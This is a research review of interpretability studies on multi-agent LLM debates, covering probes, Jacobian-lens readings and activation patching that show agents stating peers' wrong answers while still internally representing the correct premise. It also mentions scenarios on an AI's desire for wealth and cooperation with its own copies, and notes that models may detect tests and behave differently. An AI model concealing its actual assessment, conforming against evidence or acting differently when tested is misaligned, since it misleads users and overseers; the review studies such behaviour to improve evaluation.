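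It is also unclear how much the hidden states contribute. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) applied a similar log-determinant to embeddings from a separate encoder. This worked better than expected, though poorly on visual questions. A newer method, *D-Score* (2026), looks for signs of error in the hidden states of a single run instead of comparing samples.

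EigenScore has a basic limitation as a measure of latent disagreement because ten identical responses to one question have identical hidden states, and so the lowest possible spread, whether they are right or wrong. Chen and colleagues tried to reduce such overconfident errors by cutting off extreme values in the hidden states, which raised AUROC by at most 0.018. Tan and colleagues' probes for self-consistent errors avoid this limitation because they test each state for signs of error instead of comparing states.

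### A probe for agreement

Simhi, Nikankin and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Forest for the Trees*, used a probe to track agreement through whole conversations. They gave two copies of one model opposing personas and asked them to choose between two options. In one scenario, the copies discussed whether the agent should charge nothing or at least $200 an hour for solving world hunger. One persona valued its own resources, and the other wanted humans to control them.

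The scenarios came from five datasets, which covered personal traits such as impulsivity and empathy, managers' choices between a goal and avoiding harm, an AI system's desire for wealth, its willingness to cooperate with another copy of itself, and survey questions on which two countries differ. The researchers ran up to 300 scenarios per dataset with each of three models, Ministral-3-14B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B, using greedy decoding.

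Each conversation lasted ten rounds. In every round, both agents gave their reasons and ended with the letter A or B. Software removed the letter before the other agent saw the response, so each agent saw only the other's arguments. The prompt instructed agents to raise new points and to change their position only if the other agent's reasoning persuaded them.

For the probe, the researchers labelled an agent's turn "agree" (+1) if its letter matched the one its peer had given in the previous round, and "disagree" (−1) otherwise. They took the hidden state **h** at the token where the agent committed to A or B, from a layer 85% of the way through the network. They then found the weights **w** that minimised

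Σ [label − (**h** − **μ**)·**w**]² + λ|**w**|²

where **μ** is the average hidden state and λ sets the penalty on large weights. After scaling **w** to length 1, they used (**h** − **μ**)·**w** as the reading of internal agreement.

Agreement is harder to read from an agent's hidden state than the agent's answer is. Two agents agree if both choose A or both choose B, so one agent's choice alone doesn't show whether they agree. Even if the hidden state encoded the two agents' choices separately, a linear probe could not derive agreement from them. The probe can detect agreement only if the model has already combined the two choices.

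The researchers balanced the labels within each turn, so the probe could not succeed just by detecting how late in the conversation it was. They trained it on 70% of the scenarios, using only turns before either agent had changed its answer. All the "agree" examples therefore came from conversations where the agents agreed from the start. The researchers then applied the probe to conversations that began in disagreement.

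### Single conversations

In single conversations, the reading moved up and down far more than the stated answers did.

| Model | Began in disagreement | Ended in disagreement | Answer changes per agent | Turns on which the reading changed direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral | 42.5% | 18.4% | 2.48 | 63–71% |
| Qwen | 42.6% | 25.1% | 1.25 | 58–62% |
| Gemma | 69.2% | 60.9% | 0.26 | 54–61% |

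The last column gives the range across datasets. A change of direction means the reading rose and then fell, or fell and then rose. Gemma's agents rarely changed their answers, yet their readings changed direction on more than half of the turns. Simhi and colleagues conclude that the reading does not reliably track stated agreement within a conversation.

Random numbers would produce similar rates. In a series of independent random numbers, the middle of any three in a row is equally likely to be the largest, the smallest or in between, so the series changes direction at two thirds of its points. A series that moves up or down at random at each step changes direction at half of its points. The observed rates are close to these two values, so they are no evidence that the reading follows a steady trend in any one conversation.

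Conversations also differed greatly from one another. The researchers measured this variation on a scale from 0 to 1 and got values between 0.90 and 0.99. The square of each value is the share of the variance that lies between conversations at the same turn, so the average change from turn to turn accounts for at most about a fifth. A logistic-regression probe gave similar results.

The stated letters are not a perfect reference either. In the first two rounds of the world-hunger conversation, which used Ministral, all four responses argued for charging $200, but each agent once ended with the letter for charging nothing. The agents' letters differed in both rounds, although their arguments agreed. In the second round, both agents swapped letters, so each matched its peer's previous answer but not its current one, and the two ways of counting agreement gave opposite results. In 48.3% of Ministral's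 conversations, both agents changed their answers in the same round at least once.

### Agreement as a two-state process

Simhi and colleagues next looked at many conversations together, starting with the stated answers. They treated each pair of agents as being in one of two states, agreement or disagreement. In a first-order Markov process, the chance of moving to the other state depends only on the current state. Such a process requires two numbers, *a* for the chance that an agreeing pair disagrees in the next round and *b* for the chance that a disagreeing pair agrees.

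Suppose that *a* is 0.1, *b* is 0.3 and 100 pairs all begin in disagreement. After one round, 30 pairs agree. In the next round, 27 of those still agree and 21 of the other 70 join them, which makes 48. After three rounds, about 59 agree. Growth slows as fewer disagreeing pairs remain, and it stops when equal numbers move in each direction, at *b*/(*a* + *b*), or 75 pairs. In general, the share of pairs that agree after *t* rounds is

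*p*(*t*) = [*b*/(*a* + *b*)] × [1 − (1 − *a* − *b*)ᵗ]

The researchers estimated *a* and *b* from the training conversations. The resulting curves missed the actual agreement rates by 7.1 percentage points on average, compared with 12.2 points for a constant rate. Using the last two states instead of one reduced the error only to 6.3 points. Stated answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro followed a similar pattern.

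The model can fit the average well even if individual pairs behave differently. Suppose half the pairs never agree, while the other half have a 60% chance of agreeing in each round and then never disagree again. The average curve is the same as if every pair had a 30% chance per round of changing state in either direction. Because Simhi and colleagues estimated *a* and *b* from the changes rather than from the curve, such an extreme mixture would have fitted badly. With an average error of seven points, smaller differences between pairs are still possible.

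### Averages of the hidden-state reading

When the researchers averaged the internal readings over all conversations at each turn, the averages usually rose as stated agreement did. They described the relationship with a power law:

average reading = α*p*^γ + β

Here *p* is the agreement rate from the Markov model, α and β set the scale and starting point, and γ sets the shape. If γ is 1, the reading rises in proportion to agreement. If γ is larger, most of the rise comes at higher agreement rates. For the managers' choices, γ was 1.3 in Gemma and 8.7 in Qwen. When half the pairs agreed, the fitted curve had completed 40% of its rise in Gemma and only 0.2% in Qwen. The relation between stated and internal agreement therefore differed between the two models, even for the same scenarios.

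They scored the curves on held-out conversations using a rescaled *R*², the share of variance a curve explains. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.67 means the curve explains about half the variance, and 0.5 is no better than predicting the mean.

| Model | Traits | Surveys | Managers | Self-cooperation | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Qwen | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.87 |
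| Gemma | 0.92 | 0.35 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.55 |

Eleven of the fifteen curves fit the data better than a flat line at the mean, but only seven explained at least half the variance. Simhi and colleagues attribute the other four curves' failure to average readings that hardly changed over the conversation. The law had three adjustable parameters to fit only nine points per curve, and in two of Ministral's datasets γ reached 10, the highest value allowed. The results support a link between the averages more strongly than they support this formula.

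To check that averaging alone didn't create the link, the researchers trained a probe on shuffled labels. In Ministral, the mean score fell from 0.67 to 0.42. The fit was worse at every other layer they tried. Reading the hidden state at the start of the response, before the agent had written its reasons, gave a mean score of 0.67 across models, compared with 0.59 at the final letter. This fits Batra and colleagues' finding that peers' messages often shift an agent's answer before it writes anything.

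### A change of answer before a change in the reading

Simhi and colleagues also examined what happens around the moment when one agent switches to its peer's answer. They compared readings from one round before the switch to three rounds after it with readings from pairs that had agreed from the beginning. To measure how different the two sets were, they used

Δ = 2 × |AUROC − 0.5|

which is 0 if the sets are indistinguishable and 1 if they do not overlap. Chance differences would give 0.04 to 0.09. The observed values were higher in every case and fell with each round after the switch. The researchers conclude that agents state their agreement before their hidden states fully reflect it.

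The choice of comparison group allows another explanation for the lag. An agent that has switched has its own earlier arguments for the other option in its context, while an agent that agreed from the start does not. This alone could make their hidden states differ, and the difference could shrink as new arguments accumulate. The lag remained when the probe was trained only on the first round of discussion, but that did not remove the difference in context. A better comparison group would be pairs that once disagreed but had since agreed for many rounds.

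The researchers also looked for signs of hesitation in the text. Qwen and Gemma used more hedging phrases in the three rounds after a switch than in other rounds. But the list included "convinced me", "I was wrong" and "change my position", which agents would use to announce a switch rather than express doubt about it. The researchers had also prompted agents to say explicitly when they updated their position.

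### What the varying readings could mean

The readings may have reversed because the agents' internal positions really do vary. Agents had to bring in new points every round, and an agent working through its peer's best argument may represent the dispute differently from one defending its own side. Lampinen and colleagues found large, systematic swings of this kind when they gave Gemma a scripted argument between two copies of a language model about whether they were conscious. The factuality reading for statements about consciousness switched back and forth with the side Gemma was playing. A science-fiction story about a conscious language model had much less effect, so the researchers attribute the swings to role-play rather than to changes in belief. In Simhi and colleagues' experiment, though, each agent kept the same persona throughout, so a change of role cannot explain why its reading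 reversed so often.

The probe may also be too noisy to measure one turn. If agreement raised the reading by half a standard deviation, an agreeing turn would score higher than a disagreeing one only 64% of the time, but an average over 100 agreeing turns would almost always exceed an average over 100 disagreeing ones. Single readings would then be erratic and averages orderly, as observed. Simhi and colleagues argue that aggregation does more than reduce variance, but their shuffled-label test shows only that the probe contains some information about agreement. They do not report its accuracy on single held-out turns, which would show how much information it contains.

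Part of the noise could come from using one direction for the whole conversation. When the researchers trained a separate probe for each turn, the directions changed gradually, especially in the first few turns. Lampinen and colleagues found a more serious form of this problem in a conversation about consciousness. Their factuality readings reversed for questions on that topic but stayed roughly stable for general science questions, even though they had included opposite-day examples in the training data. A reversed reading can therefore mean either that the model's position has changed or that the direction no longer has its original meaning.

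*How Do LLMs Persuade?* (2025) reports that linear probes could find the point in a conversation at which someone was persuaded, usually in the last one or two turns of synthetic conversations and around the middle of human ones. The model only read the human conversations, and representing that someone else has changed their mind is a different task from taking a position in an argument.

The third problem is that Simhi and colleagues trained their probe to predict stated agreement, so a perfect probe would reproduce the stated answers and never reveal hidden disagreement. Any difference between the probe's reading and the stated answer counts as an error in training, and the same data cannot settle whether it is instead a sign of hidden disagreement. A difference would be stronger evidence of hidden disagreement if it predicted something else, such as the agent switching back in the next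 round or giving other answers when resampled from the same context. Ni and Zou also began by reading the answer at the point where the agent stated it, but then turned to a premise that no agent states, so that the content they looked for was separate from the stated answer.

### Agents that exchange hidden states

In some newer systems, agents pass hidden states or other internal vectors to one another instead of text. *Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026) reviews eighteen such methods. The argument for them is that text discards information. A token carries at most about 17 bits, while Liu puts the raw capacity of a hidden state at more than 40,000 bits. *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* reports that LatentMAS, in which each agent passes its working memory to the next, was more accurate than text-based systems and generated far fewer tokens.

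Better accuracy doesn't prove that the receiving agent uses what the sender computed. Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, tested this by replacing the message just before it reached the receiver. In one condition the receiver got no message, and in another it got one that the sender had produced for a different question. The overall effect of communication then splits into two parts:

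overall effect = effect of a message about another question + extra effect of the right message

On school mathematics problems, communication lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 1.0 percentage point. A message about another question lowered it by 6.2 points, and the right content recovered 5.2 of those points. In the larger Qwen3-8B, a message about another question raised accuracy, and the right content lowered it. On harder problems, Qwen3-4B gained 15 points from communication, and 8.3 of those points remained when the message was about another question. The receiver may therefore benefit from processing extra vectors, whatever they contain.

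Other tests of LatentMAS and similar systems support the same conclusion. *On the Role of Learned Alignment Matrices in LatentMAS* reports that removing the transfer between agents left accuracy on mathematics and science about the same or better. The transfer helped with writing code, but exchanging text helped more. *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (2026) finds that the transferred content clearly matters when the receiver needs information that only the sender has. This is rarely the case for agents that all start with the same question.

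*What Do Latent Agents Actually Represent?* examined the hidden states in a four-agent system. Each agent's role could be identified almost perfectly from these states, but the agents' information was highly redundant. The states also indicated whether an answer was correct, but those of a single agent working alone did so equally well. A probe that can tell the four agents apart may therefore be detecting their assigned roles. Similarly, Batra and colleagues could read a peer's status from hidden states even when that status had little effect on the answer. If the four agents agree, their distinct hidden states are not evidence that they reached the answer independently.

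## Experiments on premises that agents represent but do not state

A probe trained on stated agreement cannot distinguish hidden disagreement from its own error, so Ni and Zou looked for a premise that no agent states. They used questions with an unstated middle step and tested whether agents that had given in to their peers still represented the middle step of their original answer.

### Questions with an unstated link

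In the Sagrada Familia example, the agent has to get from the church to Spain and from Spain to Madrid. Ni and Zou call Spain, the middle entity, the bridge. Three scripted peers answer Rome, which is correct for a different question, about a landmark in Italy. A moderator then asks the agent to answer again, and the researchers read its hidden state at the last position before the new answer. Neither "Spain" nor "Italy" appears in the transcript, so any trace of Spain in the hidden state must come from the model's own processing.

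Most of the questions came from TwoHopFact, a collection of 45,595 two-step statements. Ni and Zou kept a statement only if the model could complete the first step, the second step and the whole correctly, which left 3.2% to 9.2% of the statements, depending on the model. The filter makes sense because an agent that never connected the church with Spain has no premise to keep, but the results apply only to this small share. The researchers also chose categories in which the bridge was readable when agents answered alone. After the first round, they dropped every question the agent had answered wrongly, which left 476 to 668 questions per model.

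The Sagrada Familia question is a clear example but not a typical one. In three of the four models, no agent gave in on a question about a capital city, and in the fourth only 14 did. Nearly all the evidence comes from other categories, such as questions about a person's country of birth, where the bridge is the city of birth.

### Two lenses

A lens translates a hidden state from an intermediate layer into a ranking of the words in the model's vocabulary. The older logit lens treats the intermediate state as if it were the final one:

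word probabilities = softmax(**W** norm(**h**))

Here **h** is the hidden state, norm is the rescaling the model applies before its output, and **W** contains the unembeddings of all tokens. This works if an intermediate layer stores "Spain" along the same direction as the last layer, but often it does not. According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), the logit lens favours certain tokens, is unreliable in early layers and fails entirely on some models.

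Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a correction called the Jacobian lens. For each layer, they calculate how a small change in each coordinate of the hidden state would change each coordinate of the final state, at the same position and at later ones. These numbers form a matrix, the Jacobian. It varies with the text, so they average it over a thousand prompts to get one matrix **J** per layer:

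word probabilities = softmax(**W** norm(**Jh**))

If **J** leaves every vector unchanged, the formula reduces to the logit lens. The top-ranked words are those the hidden state would make the model more likely to write, immediately or later, on average across contexts.

In one test, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The lens showed "spider" in intermediate layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they swapped the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction, the most likely answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step prompts, such swaps produced the answer that fitted the new entity 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The lens can therefore find intermediate steps that a model uses, at least when no one is pressing it to answer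 differently.

The method works one token at a time, so some readings are ambiguous. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that "photo" in the ranking could be part of "photoperiodism" or of another word. The ranking also shows which concepts are present but not how they relate, so finding both "Spain" and "Italy" would not reveal which country the model connects with the church.

### Scoring and registration

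A country's name might rank highly for reasons that have nothing to do with the question. Ni and Zou therefore compared each bridge with a control entity, the bridge of an unrelated fact from the same category. For the Sagrada Familia, the control might be Japan. They counted a hit in a layer if any main word of the entity's name, identified by its first token, was among the top 100 tokens. That is less than 0.1% of any of the four models' vocabularies. An agent's score is then

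share of layers with a hit for the original bridge − share of layers with a hit for the control

If Spain is a hit in six of eight layers and Japan in none, the score is 0.75. The published figures are averages over agents, so a score of 0.22 could mean a clear trace in about a fifth of the agents or a patchy trace in all of them.

For each model, the researchers used a separate set of questions to choose the layers, categories and hypotheses, and registered these before running the test. The main hypotheses were that agents that gave in would score above zero for their original bridge, that these agents would also represent the bridge behind the peers' answer, and that the Jacobian lens would find the original bridge more often than the logit lens. For Gemma, however, they predicted that the Jacobian lens would have no such advantage.

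The researchers changed the rules between models, but always before the test runs on that model. A planned top-10 threshold selected no layers in the first model, so they replaced it with the top 100. In Qwen3.6-27B, the original rule for choosing layers selected only one layer, near the output, where the two lenses gave the same result. They wrote a new rule that favoured layers where the Jacobian lens did better, and also used it for Llama. For these two models, the comparison of lenses can therefore show only whether the Jacobian lens keeps this advantage when agents give in.

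### What agents represented after giving in

The table shows how often agents gave in to three peers, and their average scores for the original bridge.

| Model | Gave in | Score when peers agreed with the agent | Score after giving in | Score after giving in, logit lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
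| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 |

In the first three models, agents stated their peers' answer while their hidden states still contained the bridge to the answer they had abandoned. Llama's score was statistically above zero but negligible.

Qwen3.5-4B gave in on few questions, and the bridges in those questions were already easier to read before the peers spoke, so its high score does not mean that giving in strengthened the premise. When Ni and Zou compared the same questions, giving in lowered the score in every model, to 89% of the score with agreeing peers in Qwen3.5-4B, 52% in Qwen3.6-27B, 28% in Gemma and 6% in Llama. Distraction can also lower the score. When one peer merely mentioned a different bridge and agents kept their answers, the score fell from 0.50 to 0.19 in Qwen3.6-27B and from 0.52 to 0.20 in Llama.

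Agents that gave in also represented the bridge behind the peers' answer, with scores of 0.40, 0.16 and 0.21 in the first three models. The scores were 0.03 or less when a peer only mentioned the wrong answer and the agent kept its own. In most categories, however, the peers' answer fits many bridges. If the peers name France as someone's country of birth, the city could be Paris, Lyon or hundreds of others, so the scores may reflect words that the model associates with the answer rather than an inferred premise. In questions about capitals, where the answer does determine the bridge (Rome implies Italy), the 14 agents that gave in scored only 0.02 above the baseline. Ni and Zou therefore do not claim that agents infer the premise behind their peers' answer.

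The scores for the original bridge depend heavily on the threshold:

| Model | Top 10 | Top 100 | Top 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.12 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The bridge is thus rarely one of the most prominent words in the hidden state. Qwen3.5-4B's score falls at the widest threshold because the control also enters the top 500 more often. Comparing ranks, which requires no threshold, supports the main finding in all four models. The original bridge ranked about 25 times higher than the control in Qwen3.5-4B, 7 times higher in Gemma and 3 to 3.5 times higher in the other two.

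The Jacobian lens's advantage is less robust. Without a threshold, the advantage disappeared in Qwen3.6-27B and reversed slightly in Gemma. The Gemma result also depends on which model the researchers used to fit the lens. They fitted the main version on the instruction-tuned model they tested, while a version fitted on the base model scored only 0.11.

### Hiding the agent's earlier answer

An agent that has already answered "Madrid" can infer Spain by rereading its answer. To rule this out, Ni and Zou registered a second experiment with two versions. In one, they replaced the agent's first answer with "(answer submitted)". In the other, they removed the first round, so the agent first answered after hearing its peers.

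| Model | Gave in: visible | Gave in: hidden | Gave in: no first answer | Score: visible | Score: hidden | Score: no first answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 89% | 62% | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 73% | 77% | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 36% | 43% | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 71% | 60% | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.39 |

All four models, including Llama, represented the original bridge in both versions. An agent can therefore compute the premise of the correct answer from the question while stating a different answer. Calling the premise "retained" is slightly misleading, since an agent that never answered had nothing to retain. The prediction that answering earlier would strengthen the premise held only in Gemma.

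Seeing its own earlier answer made Qwen3.5-4B far less likely to give in. The effect was smaller in Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma. This fits Batra and colleagues' finding that models favour an answer labelled as their own. Llama, however, gave in more often when it could see its earlier answer. On questions where agents gave in under both conditions, hiding the answer lowered Qwen3.5-4B's score by 0.44 and raised Llama's by 0.23. Part of Qwen3.5-4B's original score of 0.85 therefore depended on the visible answer.

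### Why a near-zero score does not prove persuasion

Ni and Zou ran two controls, and the results are evidence against interpreting a low score, such as Llama's 0.03, as a sign that the agents had been persuaded.

The researchers had first tried to read the answer itself, using multiple-choice questions. To check the method, a coordinator told the agent which letter to report regardless of its own answer, so that its preferred and stated letters differed by design. The lens ranked the preferred letter first in none of 1,000 cases, so the method could not detect the kind of discrepancy they were looking for. Among agents that gave in to peers, the lens ranked the original letter first about 6% of the time. Without the check, the researchers could have taken this as evidence that the other 94% had changed their minds.

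The second control used the two-step questions. A coordinator again told every agent what to state, whatever it believed, and nearly all complied.

| Model | Score when answering alone | Score when told what to say |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.73 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.63 | 0.04 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.79 | 0.01 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48 | 0.00 |

The bridge almost disappeared in three models, even though nobody had given these agents a reason to change their minds. An agent that only has to repeat an answer doesn't need to work out its own, so it may never compute the bridge at that point. A low score could mean that the agent was persuaded, that it skipped the computation, or that the lens missed the representation.

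The same control makes a high score more convincing. When the agent was told what to say, the landmark and the agent's earlier answer were both still in the context, but in three models they did not produce a readable bridge. The higher scores under peer pressure must therefore reflect more than the words "Sagrada Familia" activating a representation of Spain whatever the agent is doing.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) used the Jacobian lens to look for words related to falsity in a model that was answering from a false statement in its prompt. It found no evidence that the model considered the statement false. The model may have accepted the statement, or it may have followed it without assessing it. This result is informative only if the lens can detect when a model is known to consider a statement false.

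### Steering toward the abandoned premise

To test whether agents could still use the bridge, Ni and Zou changed their hidden states just before the answer:

**h** → **h** + α‖**h**‖**d**

Here **d** is a unit vector associated with an entity, ‖**h**‖ is the length of the hidden state, and α sets the relative size of the push. They applied the push to one layer at a time in agents that had given in and recorded how often the original answer became the most likely one.

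At an α of 0.2, a push toward the original bridge restored the original answer in 41% of cases in Qwen3.5-4B and 19% in Qwen3.6-27B. Pushes toward a control bridge restored it in 8% and 9% of cases respectively, and pushes in random directions in 6% and 5%. In Gemma, the original bridge did no better than the control, at 4% or less, and in Llama it never restored the answer. The intervention worked in every model, since a push toward the original answer restored it in 66–98% of cases.

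These tests were exploratory, and the researchers picked the most effective α after seeing the results. For Qwen3.6-27B, the confidence intervals for the original and control bridges touch. The result for Qwen3.5-4B is much clearer. It shows that the model could still infer Madrid from Spain while its peers' answers were in the context, but not that the weaker trace of Spain already in the hidden state had any effect. Removing that trace and measuring whether the original answer became less likely would test this more directly.

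The push may have been too narrow to work in Gemma, or the model may represent the bridge without using it. Gurnee and colleagues found a clear case of a model representing a concept without using it for the task. While Claude read a Spanish passage, the lens showed the word "Spanish" at similar rates whether the task was to name the language, name a famous author who wrote in it, or continue the text. Replacing "Spanish" with "French" changed which language and author Claude named, but Claude still continued the text in Spanish.

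*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (Davide and Collovà, 2026) took the opposite approach and removed the false answer, using a single model, the Italian Minerva-7B. The experiment asked the model questions that took a falsehood for granted. In 25 cases the model went along with the falsehood while the Jacobian lens still showed the true entity. Removing the false entity's direction from the hidden states restored the correct answer in 11 of them, and removing a random direction restored none. But removing the false entity's direction also makes its name harder for the model to write, so the correct answer may have returned partly because the main alternative was suppressed. The experiment also trained a probe that distinguished true from false statements with 77% accuracy. Removing the probe's direction restored no correct answers, another case in which readable information had no demonstrated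 effect on the output.

### Votes read from hidden states

If the hidden states of agents that give in still contain traces of a better answer, using those traces might improve the group's decision. Ni and Zou tested this in unscripted debates between three copies of each model. The candidates were the agents' first-round answers, and each agent's hidden-state vote went to the candidate that the Jacobian lens ranked highest. The table shows how often the winning answer was correct after the agents had read one another's answers once.

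| Model | Stated votes | Hidden-state votes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.71 | 0.69 |

Hidden-state votes were at first no more accurate than stated votes in any model, and in three models this remained true in later rounds. In Qwen3.6-27B, however, the accuracy of stated votes fell to 0.30 and then recovered to 0.44, while that of hidden-state votes stayed between 0.66 and 0.69. Of 648 agents that had been right, 414 switched to an answer that no peer had given and only two adopted a peer's answer, so conformity does not explain the fall. The researchers could not explain it either, so it only weakly supports using hidden-state votes.

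The debates also allowed a small check on the scripted experiment, using agents that started with a correct answer and then adopted a peer's wrong one. There were 29 such agents for Llama but only 11 across the other three models, too few to use. The Llama agents' average score for the original bridge was 0.20, even though they could see their earlier answer, compared with 0.03 under scripted pressure. Real debates can therefore contain unstated premises too, at least with Llama.

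The premise also fades gradually. In a longer scripted test of Qwen3.5-4B, 49 agents gave in at every round of pressure, and the average score for their original bridge fell from 0.86 in the first round to 0.54 in the third. This decline is consistent with Simhi and colleagues' observation that hidden states continue to change after an agent switches its answer.

### Where peer disagreement takes effect

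Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026), in *Not Just RLHF*, asked which layers of a model turn a correct answer into a wrong one. They gave Llama-3.1-8B 400 multiple-choice humanities questions that it could answer confidently on its own. In the pressured version, three named models argued for the same wrong option, and the text ended with a statement that all three agreed. Llama then gave the wrong answer to 76% of the questions.

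The researchers used activation patching, which copies a hidden state from one run into another:

1. Run the model on the question alone and save its hidden state in each layer, at the position just before the answer letter.
2. Run it on the pressured version, but replace the hidden state in one layer with the saved one.
3. Let the remaining layers continue, and measure how much the probability of the correct answer rises.

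Pressure had lowered that probability by 0.76 on average. Replacing the state in layers 10 to 12 made no difference, because later layers could bring in the peers' influence again. The replacement restored 0.29 in layer 14 and 0.67 in layer 16, and from layer 18 of 32 it closed 97% of the gap. The peers' messages had therefore had nearly all their harmful effect at that position by layer 18. Success in the late layers is less informative, because replacing the last layer's state reproduces the original output by construction.

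Replacing only the attention updates restored up to 0.55 in a single layer, while replacing only the feed-forward updates restored almost nothing. Mistral-7B showed the same pattern in the same layers. Replacing the state had almost no effect when all the peers gave the correct answer, so the extra text alone does not explain the result.

Making one of the three peers correct reduced the share of wrong answers from 76% to 5%, and patching linked this effect to the same layers. Kumarappan and Mujoo took hidden states from runs with one correct peer and inserted them into runs with three wrong peers. Doing this in layers 14 to 18 raised the average probability of the correct answer from 0.18 to 0.60, nearly three quarters of the improvement achieved with states from the unpressured runs. They tested this on only 50 questions.

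The location may differ between models. Batra and colleagues swapped hidden states at the words describing a peer's track record to see how long the information stayed there. In Llama, a swap at layer 12 carried over only 3% of the description's effect on the answer, so later token positions had already received almost all of it. In Qwen3.5-9B, which carries some context forward without attention, the figure was 24%. The location may also differ for other kinds of influence. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, place the influence of answers proposed by tools or retrieved documents late in the network.

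### Suppressed reasoning and represented premises

Kumarappan and Mujoo conclude that peer pressure suppresses the model's normal reasoning. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a hidden state down into many separate features, to find which features changed most under pressure. On 50 questions, resetting 100 of these features to their usual values lowered the probability of the wrong answer by 21.9 percentage points. Resetting only features that pressure had weakened lowered it by 15.6 points, and resetting only those that pressure had strengthened lowered it by 2.3.

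This supports suppression, but the correct answer gained only 3.5 points. Most of the freed probability went to the other two wrong options, so the reset features cannot contain all the reasoning the model needs. Some of them also tracked the answer letter or the subject of the question. The baseline prompts contained no peer messages, so some features may have weakened only because the prompt was different.

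This can be reconciled with Ni and Zou's finding that agents still represent the premise of the answer they abandoned, because suppression was only partial in their data. Giving in lowered the score for the original bridge in all four models, by 11% in Qwen3.5-4B and by 94% in Llama. The two studies also measured different things. A model can lose its preference for an answer letter while still representing a fact that would support that answer, and Ni and Zou's attempt to read answer letters also failed.

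Llama-3.1-8B is the only model that both studies examined internally, and their results are largely consistent. Ni and Zou looked for the bridge in layers 17 to 23, where the damage ends in the patching experiment, and found almost no trace of it when the agent's earlier answer was visible. Pushing the state toward the bridge did not restore the answer either. But Llama did represent the bridge both when its earlier answer was hidden and in free debate, so pressure doesn't always remove the premise. Ni and Zou tried the push only with the earlier answer visible, so it is still unknown whether Llama can use the bridge when it is readable.

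The findings conflict more if suppression is meant to explain conformity in general. Qwen3.5-4B still represented most of the premise, and pushing the model toward it often restored the answer, which suggests that another part of the computation had favoured the peers' answer. Kumarappan and Mujoo located the suppression only in Llama and Mistral, so their evidence does not cover Qwen3.5-4B.

Running both methods on the same two-step questions would help settle this. A researcher could take the hidden state from a run without pressure, insert it into an agent that had given in, and check whether the bridge became easier to read in later layers as the original answer returned. If the bridge and the answer both came back in Llama, but only the answer did in Qwen3.5-4B, the two models would be giving in for different internal reasons, even though their transcripts looked the same.

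## What behavioural tests of agent groups can establish

Most people who evaluate groups of agents see only transcripts, but transcripts can settle some claims. Accuracy, error rates and the stability of an answer under changed conditions are properties of the outputs, so a behavioural test measures them directly. Such a test usually can't settle whether agents support an answer independently, accept it privately or share the same reasons for it, because more than one explanation of how the outputs came about can fit.

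### Tests for six claims

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) makes this limit precise for tests of whether a model has the goals its developers intended. Let *P*(*D* | θ) be the probability that a test produces the record *D* if hypothesis θ about the model is true. If *P*(*D* | θ₁) = *P*(*D* | θ₂) for every record *D* the test could produce, then no analysis of the results can favour θ₁ over θ₂.

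An agent in a group might switch its answer because its peers' arguments convince it, or because it repeats whatever answer is most common in its context. If the peers in a test are unanimous and always give good arguments, both explanations predict a switch. Adding a condition in which unanimous peers give no arguments can separate them, because only the second explanation predicts a switch there. Each new condition rules out some explanations, but if models can detect features of a test and behave differently because of them, a finite test may never narrow the explanations down to one.

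| Claim about the group | A test that bears on it | What the test leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Score the group on questions with known answers | Accuracy on other kinds of question |
| Rate of unanimous errors | Count the wrong answers among the unanimous ones | Whether a particular unanimous answer is wrong |
| Stability | Change the peers, their order or the wording, and run the group again | The effect of changes that nobody tried |
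| Independent support | Measure error correlations in separate first answers, then remove one source of evidence and count how many agents change their answer | Shared mistakes that these questions do not expose |
| Private acceptance | Ask for a confidential answer, or ask a question that depends on the accepted one | What the agent represented when it gave its public answer |
| Shared reasons | Pose a new case in which the possible reasons lead to different answers | Which reasons produced the original answers |

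A group's behaviour can vary a great deal even when its agents stay the same. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) reports that reordering the agents in a sequential system built on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model changed its approval rate by up to 59 percentage points. A result from one ordering would therefore be weak evidence about the others.

An evaluator can test whether agents have independent support for an answer by removing documents they cite. Suppose five agents each cite a different document, but all five change their answer when the evaluator removes one of those documents. The group then had only one source of support, even though it cited five.

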